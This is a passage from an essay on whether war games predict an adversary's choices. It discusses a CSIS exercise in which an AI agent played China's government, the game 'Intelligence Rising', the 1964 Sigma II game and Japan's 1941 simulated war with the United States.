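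The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to simulate the other side. On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives played the US government in a cyber crisis set in the summer of 2027, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's designers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An agent trained on this material will probably choose hacking. It would be a poor guide to whether Chinese leaders might prefer to wait, bargain or spend the money on robots, because the material doesn't cover those decisions.

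"Intelligence Rising" has people play China, so Beijing makes its own choices in the game. But a person playing Xi for an afternoon doesn't have to worry about keeping the Party in power, and that worry affects almost everything China would do about AI.

Games with players from only one country sometimes still predict the other side's behavior correctly. In September 1964, American officials and officers played out a bombing campaign against North Vietnam in a game called Sigma II, with Americans also playing the Hanoi government. In the game, the bombing failed to make Hanoi give way. Washington began a sustained bombing campaign the following spring, and it failed in much the same way.

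A trailing state's own war games may not predict its behaviour either. In the summer of 1941, Japan's Total War Research Institute had a group of young officials and officers act as a cabinet in a simulated war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would lose, and told the real cabinet so in late August. The war minister, Tojo Hideki, is said to have replied that wars do not always go according to plan. He became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked in December.
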